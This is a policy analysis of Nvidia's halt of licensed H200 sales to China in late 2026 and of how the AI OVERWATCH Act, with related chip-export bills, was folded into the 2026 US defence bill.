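On 17 November, Colette Kress said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She had become interim chief executive when Huang resigned the week before. Nvidia also left China out of its new forecast, but that alone would not have shown that sales had stopped, because the company had done the same in August and then sold $2.4 billion there. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that Kress didn't explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

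There are several possible reasons why Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China. Beijing was holding up deliveries, and Huang, the main advocate of the sales, had left. The day before, the United States had issued rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Technopolis News concluded that Nvidia had chosen to stop the sales, but Nvidia has not confirmed this.

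It's unclear how many chips arrived. One of Reuters' sources said that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Two sources said that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales for the two quarters, which come to at most $3.3 billion, or $5,500 a chip for 600,000 chips. Another Reuters source said that an eight-chip H200 server cost about 2 million yuan in late 2025, or about $35,000 a chip including the rest of the server. Even if Nvidia charged only $22,000 a chip, $3.3 billion would pay for about 150,000 chips.

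So Nvidia probably hadn't recorded most of the stockpile as sales to China, or the sources overestimated it. If the number is right, American companies had shipped most of what the cap allowed, and Beijing was keeping the chips out.

Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's products. By October 2026 the price of an H200 server in China had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered over 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with US rules, with a total list price of more than $35 billion. *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports a Reuters review that found more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects designed around restricted Nvidia chips.

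### Which predictions held up

Critics were right that Beijing would control how dependent China became on American chips, even if the US allowed sales. Sacks accepted part of this by January, when a headline in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reported him as saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing the American strategy. Beijing's treatment of the H200 also makes it less likely that it turned down the H20 only to get a better chip, although it may have been waiting for Blackwell.

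Supporters of selling were right that Chinese companies would choose Nvidia if they could, but those companies needed their government's permission to buy. Huang claimed in December 2025 that China would no longer accept weakened chips, which looks wrong about the companies, given their orders for graphics cards.

The revenue argument has little support so far. The revenue in question is at most $3.3 billion over two quarters, under 2 per cent of the roughly $200 billion that Nvidia earned or expected to earn in that time. The graphics card orders suggest that an open Chinese market would be worth far more, so the argument might hold if both governments allowed unrestricted sales.

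The most serious warnings remain untested, because far fewer chips reached Chinese companies than the cap allowed. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* concluded that about 890,000 chips would seriously boost China's leading AI developers, but nothing close to that number is known to have entered the mainland. The effect of the smaller deliveries would be hard to isolate because leading Chinese models also show signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, possibly in other countries, according to Technopolis News. The sales also did not test whether the H200 could take customers from Huawei, because Beijing reserved much of the market for Chinese chips.

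By November 2026, the H200 approval had not led to approval of Blackwell, despite fears that it would, and the administration was tightening its controls on overseas data centres. But the administration had made that change by regulation too, and could reverse it the same way.

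## How a weaker freeze reached the 2026 defence bill

Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 18 December 2025, ten days after Trump approved H200 sales. As introduced, the bill would have made the Commerce Department notify Congress of each planned sale of advanced AI chips to China and a few other countries, then wait 30 days before licensing it (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Its only ban was a temporary pause on sales. The version the committee approved by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026 also banned chips more powerful than the H200.

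This was a narrower freeze than the one in the SAFE Chips Act, which would have banned the H200 too.

### Two tiers of chips

The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Mast filed in June for the House's defence bill, sorts data-centre chips into two tiers. The lower tier starts at the department's existing limits on processing performance and density, or at a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes a second. The department could license these chips for China after giving two congressional committees 30 days' notice, or 60 days if the notice arrived around the summer recess. It would have to refuse every application for an upper-tier chip, with no waivers.

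A chip enters the upper tier with a total processing performance of 21,000, which is also the ceiling in the January rule. It also enters with a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of 21. The H200, which uses the H100's die of 814 square millimetres, stays just below that density:

15,832 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

Chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 enter the upper tier at the department's existing limits, which are much stricter, so Nvidia could not avoid that tier by designing a new chip to fit just under the 21,000 threshold.

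| Data-centre chip | Total processing performance | Treatment under Mast's June text |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | notice to Congress, because of its memory bandwidth |
| H200 | 15,832 | notice to Congress |
| AMD MI325X | 20,920 | notice to Congress |
| B30A | about 30,000 | banned |
| A new chip as fast as the H200 | about 16,000 | banned |

The limits for new chips leave out memory bandwidth. Nvidia could therefore build a chip with the H20's processing speed and much faster memory. The department could license that chip after giving notice, but the SAFE Chips Act would ban it.

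Each notice would have to identify the buyer, the quantity and the licence conditions. The department would also have to certify that the sale had "verifiable and enforceable" safeguards against military use and would not reduce the US lead in total computing power. That would be hard to certify honestly because the January rule relies so much on Chinese buyers to report on themselves. But the administration would be certifying its own decision, and Congress could reject a weak certification only by blocking the sale.

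### Why Congress would rarely block a sale

Mast took the procedure from the Arms Export Control Act, which has required notice of major arms sales since 1976. Congress can stop a sale by enacting a joint resolution, which needs a majority in both chambers and then goes to the president. A president whose own officials had proposed the sale would presumably veto the resolution. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so 34 senators could save a sale that the rest of Congress opposed.

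Congress would also have little time. The Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to veto a bill. If he used all of them, Congress would have less than three weeks of the 30 days left to pass the resolution and override the veto. Mast's original bill included special procedures to bring a resolution to a vote quickly. His June text drops them, which would make it easier for party leaders to let the deadline pass.

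Khawam counts about 300 resolutions against arms sales under the 1976 procedure, and none blocked a sale. In 2019 both chambers passed three against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. The committee's 42 to 2 vote for the AI OVERWATCH Act was well above the two-thirds each chamber needs to override a veto, but Republicans can more easily vote for a right to review sales than vote to cancel a particular sale approved by a Republican president.

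The notice could still matter. Khawam argues that Congress has most of its influence over arms sales before the formal notice, because the State Department consults the committees informally for 20 to 40 days and usually holds a sale back if a senior member objects. But this consultation is a custom, and Mast's text requires only the formal notice. The Commerce Department would have to choose to consult earlier on chip exports, or committee members would have to pressure it to do so.

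### Does the bill intrude on the president's power?

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, opposed the bill. When a social media user described it as an assault on presidential authority, he replied, "Correct." In constitutional terms, the objection is that the president conducts foreign policy, which includes deciding what to sell to a rival power.

Khawam replies that the president controls exports only because Congress delegated its constitutional power to him. Congress has also restricted exports directly. It banned arms sales to state sponsors of terrorism, and in 1998 it moved commercial satellites to the stricter State Department system because it was worried about technology reaching China. No court has struck down the arms-sale procedure in 50 years.

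The legal objection therefore looks weak. The arms-sale procedure is legally safe partly because the president can veto a resolution, but the veto also makes it so hard to use. The practical objection is stronger, because the president can waive the ban on terrorism sponsors for essential national security reasons but could not waive Mast's ban on the strongest chips. He could not, for example, offer China a few Blackwell chips in return for rare earths, even if he thought it a good trade. Many of the bill's supporters would consider this limit an advantage.

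Some of the public opposition was misleading. A few days before the committee vote, about a dozen conservative influencers posted very similar attacks on the bill, two of which contained the same typo. Several claimed that it would let the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, "greenlight" chip sales to China, although the bill gives no member of Congress the power to approve a sale. Mast accused Huang of paying for the campaign, but nobody has shown who funded it, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection.

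### The Senate cuts the ban to 18 months

Jim Banks introduced a Senate version, S. 4456, on 30 April 2026, with Elizabeth Warren as co-lead. The Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) names four other sponsors, including Ricketts. All six except Catherine Cortez Masto also sponsor the SAFE Chips Act. The weaker bill was probably easier to pass. Trump was still refusing to allow Blackwell sales to China, so Republicans could vote to ban them without opposing him, while a ban on the H200 would have reversed his decision to allow its sale.

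In July, the bill's supporters got it into the manager's amendment to the Senate's defence bill, a package of changes backed by senior senators. *Tech* (2026), a news report reprinted by Senator Jim Banks' office, cites a source who said this version cut the ban on Blackwell-class chips from two years to 18 months.

The change may be larger than six months. Mast's text sets no end date for the ban. Its two-year period applies to the technical limits, which the department cannot alter until two years after the administration gives Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. PolicyRisk describes the same arrangement in S. 4456. But according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), the July version affirms Trump's ban and "extends it for 18 months", which suggests that the ban would expire unless Congress renewed it. If the 18 months began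 in December 2026, they would end in June 2028, about seven months before Trump leaves office.

The conditions for selling weaker chips also seem to have softened. According to Banks's May summary, the department had to certify that a buyer would not support China's military and that the sale would not harm America's technological lead. His July summary mentions neither condition. It says the department must certify that sales will not reduce US supply, break existing rules on users, or give unauthorised parties remote access. These conditions are close to those in the January rule, which Banks said the bill would write into law.

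The House and Senate versions may also differ on existing licences. Mast's text would cancel every licence already granted for chips in either tier and require the department to refuse new applications until 14 days after it delivered the AI strategy. The text sets no deadline for the strategy, so the administration could shorten the pause by writing it quickly. Banks's summaries don't mention cancelling licences. If the final bill doesn't cancel them, the ten Chinese companies that the US had approved by May to buy H200s could keep their permission.

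### The measures travelling with it

The manager's amendment included two other bills, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Together with a provision on remote access, they cover ways China could obtain computing power even if chip sales were banned.

The Chip Security Act would address smuggling by making the department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad, so that the exporter could notice if a chip had moved. A June amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026), apparently a version of the same bill, gives the department a year to impose the requirement.

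The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines, some of which Dutch and Japanese companies sell to China. If Chinese factories can use these machines to make their own chips, a US ban on chip exports may become less effective over time. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reported that the original bill would ban exports to China of deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. It would also restrict five named Chinese chipmakers and give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls before the United States extended its own rules to their companies' products. Negotiators later softened the maintenance terms. Faisal (2026), citing Bloomberg in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that the Dutch company ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China. The earlier terms would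 have banned it from servicing them.

Senator Dave McCormick backed the language on remote access, which targets Chinese companies that use advanced chips in overseas data centres. The administration's November rules already restrict such use, but only by regulation.

Banks counted measures by Ricketts, Cotton and McCormick as part of the defence bill. The Ricketts measure is almost certainly the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), which names him as lead sponsor. Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate, and McCormick contributed the remote-access language, so the three names match the three additions to Banks's own bill. Neither Banks nor the reports on the package mention the SAFE Chips Act.

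### The Nvidia affair

In November 2026, news reports said that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia chips, may have diverted some of them to China. The reports also covered Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He denies giving her confidential information and says he did not believe she was a spy.

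Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang told senators that Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia inspect some of its equipment, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia would investigate and cooperate with the government.

The affair weakened Nvidia politically because the company had been asking Congress to trust it to sell to China responsibly. But the allegations concern smuggling and overseas data centres, so they support the Chip Security Act and the remote-access language much more directly than they support a ban on legal Blackwell sales. The administration wasn't allowing those sales anyway.

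### The hearing on 3 December

Huang testified publicly as Nvidia's chief executive before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, two days after House members questioned him in private for more than 11 hours.

Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, complained in his opening statement about smuggling, intermediaries in other countries and remote access. Warren also blamed the administration. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records her asking why "our government let" Huang put national security at risk. She accused him of lying when he said that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion. He denied lying, but told Scott he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

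Huang (2026) took no position on the bills in his written statement, *Statement of Jensen Huang*. He wrote that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply. He also wrote that America should always get the most advanced chips first, which had been the aim of Banks's GAIN AI Act. Banks reminded him that Nvidia had lobbied hard against that bill and asked, "now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment.

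Huang also promoted Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's software for locating its chips. On 30 November the company had said it would require the software at foreign "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI computing power. The policy would do some of what the Chip Security Act requires, but Nvidia could drop it at any time.

Scott agreed to add the three bills to the defence bill shortly before the hearing began, so Huang's testimony did not persuade him. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. The Megaspeed reports may have helped persuade him, but the bills already had strong support in both parties months earlier.

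### Remaining opposition and latest status

The technology industry opposed all three bills in July. In September, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that the two chipmakers were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the provisions. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued for a defence bill without them in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), presenting this as a way to protect American technology without harming the chip industry. ASML also has a lot at stake, since it expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

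Banks replied that over 60 per cent of Americans opposed sending China the best chips. According to IANS, the survey he was using found that 57 per cent favoured strict limits on such sales and 36 per cent opposed them. A higher figure, 64 per cent, came from a broader question about whether chip policy should put preventing a Chinese military advantage ahead of sales abroad.

As of July, the White House had not taken a public position on the three bills. On 21 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). His statement suggests he saw no need for the bills, but it was not a veto threat. Once the bills are in the defence bill, Trump would have to veto the whole defence bill to stop them. He vetoed that year's defence bill in December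 2020 over other issues, and Congress overrode him.

Faisal wrote on 4 December 2026 that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the three bills and could release the defence bill within days. The package would ban Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. On 7 December, IANS reported that Banks was still urging the Senate to pass it.
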